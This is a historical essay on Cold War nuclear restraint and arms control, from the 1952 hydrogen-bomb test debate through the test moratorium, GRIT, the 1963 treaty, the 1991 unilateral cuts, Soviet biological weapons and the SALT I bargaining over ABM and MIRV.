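Oppenheimer tried again in 1952, as chairman of a panel advising the State Department on disarmament. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists Vannevar Bush, who had run American military science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the panel's members. The government planned to test the Teller–Ulam design on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. The panel wanted to postpone the test so that the next president could decide, and the United States could first propose an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a device. Bush testified in 1954 that this was the only kind of agreement he had thought possible with the Soviet Union, and that the test had ended the chance of it.

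Waiting would have caused some delay, but the United States would not have given up a weapon that was ready for use. The device, called Mike, weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test to stockpile hydrogen bombs. But the Truman administration went ahead on schedule. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, called this a missed chance in the New York Review of Books (1982), though he also wrote that there was no evidence that the Soviets hesitated to build the weapon.

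The most important tests of the next three years were these:

| Date | Country and test | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | US, Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | US, King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | USSR, RDS-6s ("layer cake") | 400 kilotons | Single-stage, fission and fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | US, Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage, adaptable for aircraft |
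| 22 November 1955 | USSR, RDS-37 | about 1.6 megatons | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) notes that the layer cake had 20 times the yield of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. But it was slightly weaker than King, and its designers could not scale it up as they could a two-stage bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb, RDS-37, three years after Mike. Soviet engineers had cut its yield by about half to protect people living near the test site.

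### Did Soviet work depend on American work?

The best evidence comes from *The Race Accelerates* (1996), which the Soviet weapons designer German Goncharov wrote using the Russian presidential archive. Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb began with intelligence about American research, much of it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. By the time Truman made his announcement, two teams of Soviet theorists had been studying the problem for between one and four years.

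Within four days of the announcement, the committee in charge of the Soviet nuclear programme discussed how to speed up work on a Soviet hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered a bomb of the "layer cake" design with a yield of one megaton and scheduled a test of a smaller model for June 1952. The timing suggests a reaction to the announcement, but the Soviet Union had just finished its first atomic bomb and was due to decide what to build next anyway.

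Mike may have prevented a longer delay in the Soviet programme, but it did not lead the Soviet Union to test its layer cake earlier than planned. In December 1951 the Soviet government had set a test date of March 1953. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the programme, told its leaders to "marshal every effort" to finish the layer cake, but the scientists still missed the date by five months.

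Bravo mattered more, because news of the test convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had an effective design for very large bombs. By then the larger single-stage bomb that the Soviet government had ordered in November 1953 had shown little promise, and the scientists had found that their other main design, the "tube", could not work, so only a two-stage bomb was left. In March and April 1954 they worked out how radiation from a fission bomb could compress the second stage. They had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952, before Mike, so they would probably have found it eventually.

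A test can therefore help a rival just by showing that something is possible, and it may also leave physical evidence. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that British scientists learned the key to the design from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955, and argues that Soviet scientists could have learned from Mike's fallout that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. But if they had, it would be odd for their government to order a bigger single-stage bomb a year later. Holloway concludes from Goncharov's evidence that they learned nothing of interest from Mike.

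American work seems to have affected the speed and direction of the Soviet programme more than the decision to have one. Andrei Sakharov, who invented the layer cake design and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated. Sakharov was writing decades later, however, and took no part in the decisions of 1949. His view also weakens the case for the 1949 proposal more than the case for the 1952 one, because Stalin died four months after the Mike test.

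### York's alternative histories

The United States might have lost little by waiting, even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. York tested this by imagining that the United States had followed its advisers in 1950 and improved its fission bombs without developing a hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union built one.

In both of York's imagined worlds, the Soviet Union tests the layer cake in August 1953, as it really did. By then the United States has a 500-kiloton fission bomb like King, so it is not behind. It detects the Soviet test, sees that it involved fusion, and starts a crash programme with better computers and more experimental data than it had in 1950. He estimated that this programme would have produced an explosion like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956.

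In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955, as it did in reality. The two countries' first tests are then only a few months apart. York thought this would not have mattered, because building a large number of weapons after a first test typically takes several years and the United States had more production capacity. In the world he considered most probable, Soviet scientists can't learn from American tests and need until 1957 or 1958, so the United States is still first. He gave a lasting agreement much less than an even chance but thought it valuable enough to justify a small risk.

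York's argument implies that Fermi and Rabi's pledge was safe if the United States could discover a breach and catch up before the Soviet Union had enough bombs to exploit it. The Soviet archives weaken his claim about Mike, because Bravo, not Mike, redirected Soviet work. They don't affect his worst case, which already assumes that American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet Union at all.

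York assumes that the United States would have detected the 1953 test and responded quickly. Detection was likely, because the Americans had discovered the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 from radioactive air samples. But that monitoring system was barely ready in time, and without it the 1949 test might have remained secret. York also says little about how voters and allies would have reacted to a Soviet bomb that the United States could not match for several months. The missile gap suggests that they would have become alarmed before seeing figures on production capacity.

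Many people drew the opposite lesson at the time. Time magazine reported that two Washington journalists had concluded that opposition to the hydrogen bomb had delayed it and that the United States had nearly lost its superiority. The test dates don't support this conclusion. The United States exploded a two-stage device three years before the Soviet Union did, and in August 1953 the Soviet Union was still working on a less powerful design.

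### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests. It had just finished a large series, and the United States was about to begin one. Advisers in Washington recommended completing the American tests and then agreeing to a suspension. President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded more than 100 devices that year. But after two more Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested again for 34 months.

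The testing moratorium was reciprocal restraint without a treaty to define it. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials could point out that France was an American ally.

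The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. In about two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including one of 50 megatons, still the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet Union must have started preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere. When restraint covers only the final, visible step, a side that secretly prepares can gain months on one that doesn't.

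The test-ban talks resumed after the moratorium ended. On 13 November 1961 the United States proposed resuming the Geneva conference, and the Soviet Union accepted eight days later, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The two sides then negotiated over a ban through 1962, when countries carried out 178 nuclear tests, more than in any other year.

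### Osgood's scheme and how it differs from tit-for-tat

By 1962 each side had a reason to test because the other was testing. Tit-for-tat cannot end such a run of mutual defection. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way out, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

Under GRIT, a government announces that it intends to reduce tension and then takes a series of small conciliatory steps. It describes each step in advance, carries it out on schedule, and makes it easy for the rival to check. It invites the rival to reciprocate but doesn't require it to, and continues for some time without a response. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. The government always keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. If the rival tries to exploit its restraint, the government resists firmly and then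 resumes the conciliatory steps.

A tit-for-tat player would stop after the first unanswered step. Osgood wanted to continue because a suspicious rival might dismiss one friendly act as propaganda but would find a consistent series harder to dismiss. His scheme also depends more on communication, since the rival needs to know that the steps belong to one policy.

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma illustrate when this patience is worthwhile. Suppose both sides are building and getting 1 point each per round. One side then holds back for three rounds, getting 0 in each. If the rival responds after those three rounds and keeps cooperating, both get 3 per round from then on. Otherwise, the initiator returns to building. If each round is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, the initiator gives up 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points for a possible gain of 14.58. The attempt is worthwhile if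 the chance of a response is greater than about 19 per cent.

But the rival gets 5 points instead of 1 in every round that it keeps building, so it has a reason to delay. Osgood's answer was to keep the early steps small enough to be safe, but steps that small may not convince the rival that the restraint is sincere.

### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated what followed as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's.

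He could point to several exchanges. Soviet newspapers published the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced an end to the production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States agreed in October to sell wheat to the Soviet Union.

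By then the exchange was slowing down. Etzioni thought that American officials feared public hopes were rising too fast, that West Germany and other allies objected, and that Kennedy did not want to make more concessions before an election year. On this reading, the exchange slowed because the US government became afraid to continue, not because GRIT had failed.

The rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement. Some evidence for this predates the speech, since Khrushchev offered in December 1962 to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and agreed to the Moscow talks on 8 June 1963, two days before Kennedy announced them. Khrushchev also had his own reasons to improve relations with the West, because he was quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty. Kennedy gave up little for the moment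 with his promise about atmospheric tests, because both countries had finished their latest series in 1962.

One case is not enough to separate these causes completely. The crisis better explains why both leaders wanted an agreement. Etzioni's account may still be right about the summer of 1963, when the friendly moves came quickly and often in direct answer to each other. But few of them restricted weapons. Khrushchev gave up little even with the bomber announcement, since he had long preferred missiles.

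The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Banning those tests would have required some way to tell small explosions from earthquakes, and the United States wanted seven inspections a year when the Soviet Union offered three. Each country could detect tests elsewhere with its own instruments, as Fermi and Rabi had expected in 1949. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but both countries kept developing weapons through underground tests. Each carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

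Restraint that the other side ignored had less effect. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times but resumed testing in February 1987, after more than 18 months. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) studied this moratorium and other unilateral measures. It considers such measures quicker and more flexible than treaties but notes that they usually lack cooperative monitoring.

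### The cuts of 1991

After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, the American government began to worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush thought a treaty would take too long, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. His staff prepared unilateral cuts in about three weeks. Bush announced them on 27 September, and Gorbachev replied eight days later.

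| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-range weapons on land** | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads |
| **Short-range weapons at sea** | Remove from surface ships and attack submarines | Remove from surface ships and multipurpose submarines |
| **Bombers** | Take off alert | Take off alert |
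| **ICBMs** | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| **New weapons** | Cancel mobile ICBMs and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile ICBM and a short-range missile for bombers |

In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Susan Koch, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted on his own and also challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* quotes her as saying that, for most of the American measures, the United States encouraged a Soviet response but did not require one. That makes the plan closer to Osgood's scheme than to a bargain, although the steps were much larger than the ones he recommended starting with.

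Gorbachev's reply followed Bush's list so closely and so soon that it was probably not a coincidence. Bush had himself taken up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Both leaders also had other reasons to cut. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev needed to save money and hoped to raise his standing with Bush while his position at home was weakening. After German reunification, neither side had much use for nuclear artillery in the middle of Europe. The initiatives are good evidence that two governments can show restraint quickly when both already want to get rid of a weapon.

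The American cuts began almost immediately. Crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases, and by the end of the day the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years (Koch, 2012). The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time, though part of it came before Bush's speech. Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, confirmed and somewhat extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992, and by that May Russia had brought home the short-range weapons stationed in the other former Soviet republics.

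The later fate of those weapons is less certain. Eli Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the commitments were political, not legal, and included no means of verification. Inspectors never counted the warheads or watched Russia dismantle them, and in 2004 an American official said publicly that Russia had not fully kept its promises. Gorbachev had offered in his reply to negotiate a binding and verifiable treaty on short-range weapons, but according to Sokov and Potter, the United States was not prepared to do so, and the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards. Acting without a treaty made the cuts possible in weeks but left the United States unable to check what remained.

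### The biological weapons that the Soviet Union kept

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Like Oppenheimer's committee twenty years earlier, American officials were willing to give up a weapon partly because they could answer an attack with nuclear bombs. The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate in 1972 by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and possession of such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

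The Soviet Union then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran laboratories and factories for military use, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

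Some Soviet scientists didn't believe that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. If so, the United States gave up the weapon but misled the government it most needed to convince. Even without the false reports, Soviet leaders could have kept building because they expected not to be caught.

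The detection lag was about 17 years. With Axelrod's payoffs and one round a year, a permanent defector can be deterred over such a lag only if it values each year at least 0.96 times as much as the one before, and few governments are that patient. Biological weapons work is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which releases radiation and shakes the ground, because a laboratory making anthrax can look much like one making vaccines. The United States was lucky to have given up weapons it hardly wanted, so the Soviet Union gained little usable advantage from its violation.

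### Measuring reciprocity

*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) covers relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, looking for patterns across the whole period instead of individual cases. It uses event data, in which coders read news reports and score each action by one government towards another on a scale from hostile to cooperative. The scores form a time series for each direction of a relationship, such as American behaviour towards the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Freeman used these series to estimate how much each country's behaviour depended on its own past behaviour and how much on its rivals'. They found evidence of strategic reciprocity among the three countries.

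Goldstein and Freeman (1991) later argued in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* that most earlier studies had looked only at the two superpowers and that many contained errors of measurement and specification. Scholars had disagreed about whether governments were responding to each other or following bureaucratic routine. Leaving out China makes that disagreement harder to settle, since both superpowers may have been responding to China.

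George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson argued in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) that many arms races are not prisoner's dilemmas. In a game called deadlock, a government prefers building weapons to mutual restraint, even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Friendly moves cannot produce lasting cooperation with such a government unless its preferences change. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, the hydrogen bomb was probably a case of deadlock on the Soviet side.

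Event data identify deadlock poorly because they record only what governments do in public. They measure diplomacy better than weapons development, so they count the summer of 1963 as a period of strong cooperation even though both countries kept developing warheads. They also make the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention look like a cooperative reply to Nixon, because no newspaper reported the founding of Biopreparat.

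## Missile defences and multiple warheads: building during the SALT talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to the State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972*. Both governments kept building weapons while they negotiated. By May 1972 they had agreed to strict limits on missile defences but none on missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which were also new. The United States began deploying multiple-warhead missiles during the talks, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974.

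### How each weapon made the other attractive

An anti-ballistic missile system (ABM) uses radar to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) explains that the interceptors of the time carried nuclear warheads and exploded close to their targets. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV) releases several warheads and sends each to a different target.

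Suppose a country has 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. It can stop an attack by 100 missiles with one warhead each. If the attacker puts three warheads on every missile, 200 get through, without the attacker building any more launchers. A country that expects its rival to build ABM therefore has a good reason to want MIRVs.

MIRVs in turn create a reason to want ABM, because they make missiles in silos easier to destroy. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would have to fire all its missiles to destroy 500 silos. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left. Interceptors around the silos would make this harder. Without them, both sides have a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to fire as soon as their radars show an attack.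 In April 1970 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, alluded to firing on warning. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) quotes him as saying that silos might already be empty when the enemy's warheads arrived.

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union built an ABM system around Moscow. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a study based on American archives, states that this triggered the American MIRV programme. But he also dates President Johnson's approval of the programme to January 1965 and the start of construction around Moscow to the summer of 1966. If those dates are right, the United States was reacting to defences it expected the Soviet Union to build. Officials also liked MIRVs as a cheap way to add firepower, an advantage that did not depend on Soviet defences.

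Later events suggest that the second motive mattered a great deal. By 1970 the Soviet Union had nearly finished 64 launchers around Moscow and had started none elsewhere. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), CIA analysts thought it had cut back its plans because an attacker could overwhelm the system. The United States did not cut back its MIRV programme in response, even after a treaty limited Soviet defences.

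### Tests, votes and offers, 1967 to 1975

| Date | Building | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1967 | Soviet Union builds ICBMs and the Moscow ABM system | Johnson proposes talks; Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin agrees in principle but avoids the subject when they meet |
| September 1967 | US announces Sentinel, a light ABM system | |
| August 1968 | US carries out its first MIRV flight test, on the 16th | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia stops the talks from opening |
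| March 1969 | President Nixon replaces Sentinel with Safeguard, planned for 12 sites | |
| August 1969 | Senate approves Safeguard by one vote | |
| November–December 1969 | US continues MIRV tests | First round in Helsinki; neither side raises MIRVs |
| April 1970 | | Each side proposes a MIRV ban that the other rejects; Soviet Union accepts a US offer to limit ABM to capitals |
| June 1970 | First US Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, enter service | |
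| August 1970 | US has finished its MIRV tests | US offers a choice between no ABM and ABM only at capitals; Soviet Union again chooses capitals |
| March 1971 | Nixon seeks money for a possible fourth Safeguard site | US proposes four ABM sites for itself and one for the Soviet Union |
| May 1971 | | The two sides agree to negotiate an ABM treaty and a freeze on offensive missiles together |
| May 1972 | US continues to deploy MIRVs | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles |
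| May 1973 | | US proposes a halt to Soviet MIRV tests on ICBMs; Brezhnev refuses |
| Summer 1973 | Soviet Union begins MIRV tests | |
| 1974 | Soviet Union begins to deploy MIRVs | The two sides cut ABM to one site each, then agree in outline on equal limits for missiles with MIRVs |
| 1975 | US completes its force of 550 Minuteman IIIs; Congress votes to close the only Safeguard site | Talks stall over a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles |

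Kieninger dates the first American MIRV deployment to 1971 or 1972, but Minuteman III was entering service earlier, within weeks of the first serious exchange of offers on a MIRV ban.

### The MIRV offers of April 1970

Both sides proposed banning the deployment of MIRVs. The United States also wanted to ban testing and send inspectors to Soviet missile sites, but it would have allowed production. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production instead of testing, with no inspectors.

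The American version would have let the United States manufacture thousands of the MIRVs it had already tested, while preventing the Soviet Union from developing any. Under the Soviet version, the Soviet Union could have caught up in testing, and the United States could not have checked whether it was also producing and deploying MIRVs.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed the American offer to fail. Congress wanted a ban, and an offer that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse would satisfy Congress without stopping the programme. In October 1969 Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on." A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the negotiators had later asked to add a production ban to their offer, keeping the inspections, and that Washington had refused. That refusal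 is stronger evidence for Kieninger's argument than the demand for inspections, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had also made under Johnson.

In the terms of Downs, Rocke and Siverson, this looks like deadlock on the American side, because the White House preferred having MIRVs to a world in which neither country had them. The Soviet leaders' preference is less clear. The same delegate said senior Soviet officials later told him their government would have accepted a ban on MIRV tests, even though the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. The officials were speaking with hindsight, and their government's formal offer had not covered testing. Kissinger believed that the Soviet leaders were not ready for a ban, but if he had been sure of this, he could easily have checked by letting the delegation ask.

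### When a tested weapon becomes hard to ban

Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Radar and other instruments, however, can observe the warheads separating during a flight test. In March 1970 Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, wrote in a memo that a workable ban on multiple warheads therefore had to cover flight tests. A ban on deployment alone would need random inspections of warheads on missiles, which the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse (Spiers, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, 1970).

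As with the hydrogen bomb, a test ban restrains only a country that still needs to test. Spiers thought the United States could deploy MIRVs with confidence without testing them again. He thought the Soviet Union still needed to test, although the Pentagon disagreed. A ban would therefore have been a poor bargain for the Soviet Union. It would have stopped the Soviets from catching up and required them to trust the United States not to install warheads that no satellite could see.

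The best time for a ban was therefore between the first American test in August 1968 and early 1970. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles only seven times, with 21 more tests scheduled for the following year. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on tests. In May and June Gerard Smith, who was to lead the American delegation, proposed a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen launcher numbers and banned MIRVs and ABM. Kissinger advised Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options, and Nixon did not allow Smith to present the plan to the Soviet Union. Time magazine reported before the talks opened that MIRV was already "practically operational" and that the Soviet negotiators would probably stall until their country had caught up.

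A test ban becomes more attractive to the leading side once that side has finished its own tests, because the ban then restricts only its rival. By March 1973 Kissinger was saying privately that without limits on Soviet MIRVs the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger later admitted that he found the American position on MIRVs embarrassingly cynical.

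Smith's agency had predicted the problem in 1969. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, could carry about seven times as much as a Minuteman, and the agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on each one by 1978. With eight warheads each, 400 SS-9s could deliver 3,200. The United States could therefore have foreseen that its lead would be temporary.

It is harder to say whether American MIRVs caused the Soviet ones. The CIA noticed the first signs of a Soviet programme by June 1969, only ten months after the first American flight test, so Soviet designers had probably started work before that test. They could have been reacting to what they knew of American plans, or using the spare capacity of their large missiles. The United States refused to trade MIRVs away, which removed the best chance of finding out whether the Soviet Union would have stopped.

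### Why ABM was easier to limit

Safeguard was expensive, and few experts thought it would work well. Nixon wanted it to protect missile silos and to stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment that would have blocked deployment while allowing research, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to save Safeguard. Congress then funded two sites, in North Dakota and Montana.

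Doubts about Safeguard grew after the vote. In January 1970 the president's science advisers reported that it would make little difference to how many Minuteman missiles survived an attack. In April scientists at Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that the radars could not distinguish warheads from decoys such as balloons. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff passed on an estimate that, against the worst attack expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten missiles.

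MIRVs had none of these problems. They worked, and they added warheads without new silos. The military supported them so strongly that the Joint Chiefs agreed to Johnson's negotiating position only after the first MIRV test. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke calling on both countries to suspend deploying new strategic weapons, but the resolution could not stop the MIRV programme while Congress kept funding it. Safeguard was more vulnerable to opposition because every site required a new decision and faced a close vote.

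ABM limits were also easier to verify. A nationwide system would need large radars that took years to build and that satellites could easily see. Spiers worried most that the Soviet Union might secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads, but the upgraded missiles would have needed those radars too.

The Soviet Union wanted limits on ABM systems. In November 1969 Semenov told the Americans that even a thin system might grow into one that would help its owner strike first. The following April, the United States offered to restrict ABM to the two capitals. Burr thinks that Kissinger probably expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would have helped him get money for Safeguard, but the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest. American officials then worried that the news would leak, because Congress would be even less willing to pay for a nationwide system if it knew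 the Soviet Union would accept defences around only the two capitals.

The White House spent the next year and a half trying to withdraw its own offer. It proposed allowing four American sites for one Soviet site, then three, then two. None of these proposals changed the Soviet position much. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, one at its capital and one at a missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. Congress refused to fund a site in Washington, so in 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site, and the United States kept its North Dakota site until Congress closed it.

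The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Some of these, such as lasers in orbit, were so far off that an American diplomat compared them to Buck Rogers science fiction. The Joint Chiefs opposed the restrictions, but Kissinger thought such systems would not be a practical problem until the 1980s, and Nixon agreed to ban them. The negotiators took up these weapons early enough to ban them, which they had not done with MIRVs.

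### What happened to the numbers

Before Minuteman III, each of the 1,054 American ICBMs carried one warhead. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office include a plan to roughly double the number of Minuteman warheads without adding launchers. By 1975 the Air Force had done so, with 1,650 warheads on its 550 Minuteman IIIs and one on each of its other 504 missiles, for a total of 2,154. Meanwhile, the Navy was fitting submarines with a new missile, Poseidon, which carried about ten warheads each.

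In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that the missiles SALT I allowed would carry about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. His estimate assumed that the Soviet Union would not deploy MIRVs. The Soviets deployed them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. Some American forecasters expected them to have 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but the actual number stayed far below that.

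The five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers but not warheads. It froze ICBM launchers at those already in service or under construction, so the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started but could not start more. According to the Defense Department's official history, the Soviet ICBM limit was 1,618. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 modern launchers at sea, far more than it had.

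The freeze may have prevented some further construction, but Kissinger's office conceded that the Soviet Union perhaps had not intended to build more ICBMs. The office also wrote in its notes that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford provisionally agreed that each country could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. By then the United States had deployed most of its Minuteman IIIs, and the limit left the Soviet Union plenty of room to keep deploying missiles with MIRVs.

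The ABM Treaty passes a stricter test, because the United States gave up nearly all of a programme its president wanted. But Kissinger's office thought Congress would never have funded full Safeguard. The treaty's main benefit to the United States was probably a firm limit on Soviet defences. In 1970 the State Department estimated that without an agreement the Soviet Union could have up to 2,100 ABM launchers by the end of the decade, although it had shown little sign of building them.

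### Did Safeguard buy the treaty?

Nixon and Kissinger thought of Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and there is a good case that it worked as one. The Soviet negotiators were clearly worried about it. In January 1970 State Department officials warned that if Congress refused to fund Safeguard's next phase, the Soviet Union might lose almost all its incentive to accept limits on ABM. The Soviet Union preferred a treaty on ABM alone, which would have left its offensive build-up unrestricted, and proposed one in the summer of 1970 and again that December. Kissinger refused because he wanted to use ABM to get limits on Soviet offensive missiles. In April 1971 the Soviet government agreed to discuss ABM and offensive missiles together.

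On this account, Safeguard mainly secured the freeze on offensive missiles that came with the ABM Treaty, since the Soviet Union wanted the treaty anyway. The freeze had some value, but not much, for the reasons above. It is also hard to show that the later requests for more sites achieved anything further. The Soviet Union had agreed to limit missile defences to the capitals in April 1970, when Congress had funded just two sites, and it did not make a better offer as Nixon asked for a third and a fourth.

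Safeguard was a bargaining chip, but it also became an obstacle to an agreement. In March 1971 Nixon worried that senators who had backed Safeguard would turn against the talks if a treaty threatened the sites they had voted for. That worry helps explain the four-to-one offer, which his own negotiators thought was hopeless. In August Kissinger told Harold Brown, then a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". Kissinger wanted to keep them because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on the Soviet Union.

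That same month, Smith was urging the White House to propose a complete ban on ABM systems. Semenov had shown interest in private, though in the formal talks he still asked that each side be allowed to defend its capital. Nixon told Smith not to pursue a ban, arguing that it was incompatible with what the two sides had announced in May. The Soviet Union might well have said no, since it would have had to tear down the Moscow system. But Nixon turned down the chance to trade away all of Safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he built it only to trade.

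### Warnke's objection and his alternative

Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official under Johnson who later became President Carter's chief arms negotiator, thought bargaining chips were self-defeating. In a passage Arms Control Wonk quotes, he argued that buying unnecessary weapons to gain strength in negotiations would produce "only a comparable response from the other side". The talks would then encourage the arms race. A related worry is that a weapon bought as a bargaining chip becomes permanent once enough people depend on it.

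Safeguard is a poor example of either problem. The Soviet Union did not respond with a larger ABM system, and Congress closed the American site soon after it opened. The Soviet Union did match American MIRVs, but the White House had never wanted to trade those. Warnke's argument fits the aftermath of SALT I better. His grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, writes that the Senate gave its approval in return for a large programme of new American weapons. Kissinger's office had also argued in its briefing notes that a new submarine, later called Trident, and the B-1 bomber would strengthen the American position in the next round. By March 1974 Kissinger was complaining that he had nothing left to offer the Soviet Union. The next month he considered giving up either Trident or the B-1 to get limits on Soviet MIRVs, but he did not make the trade.

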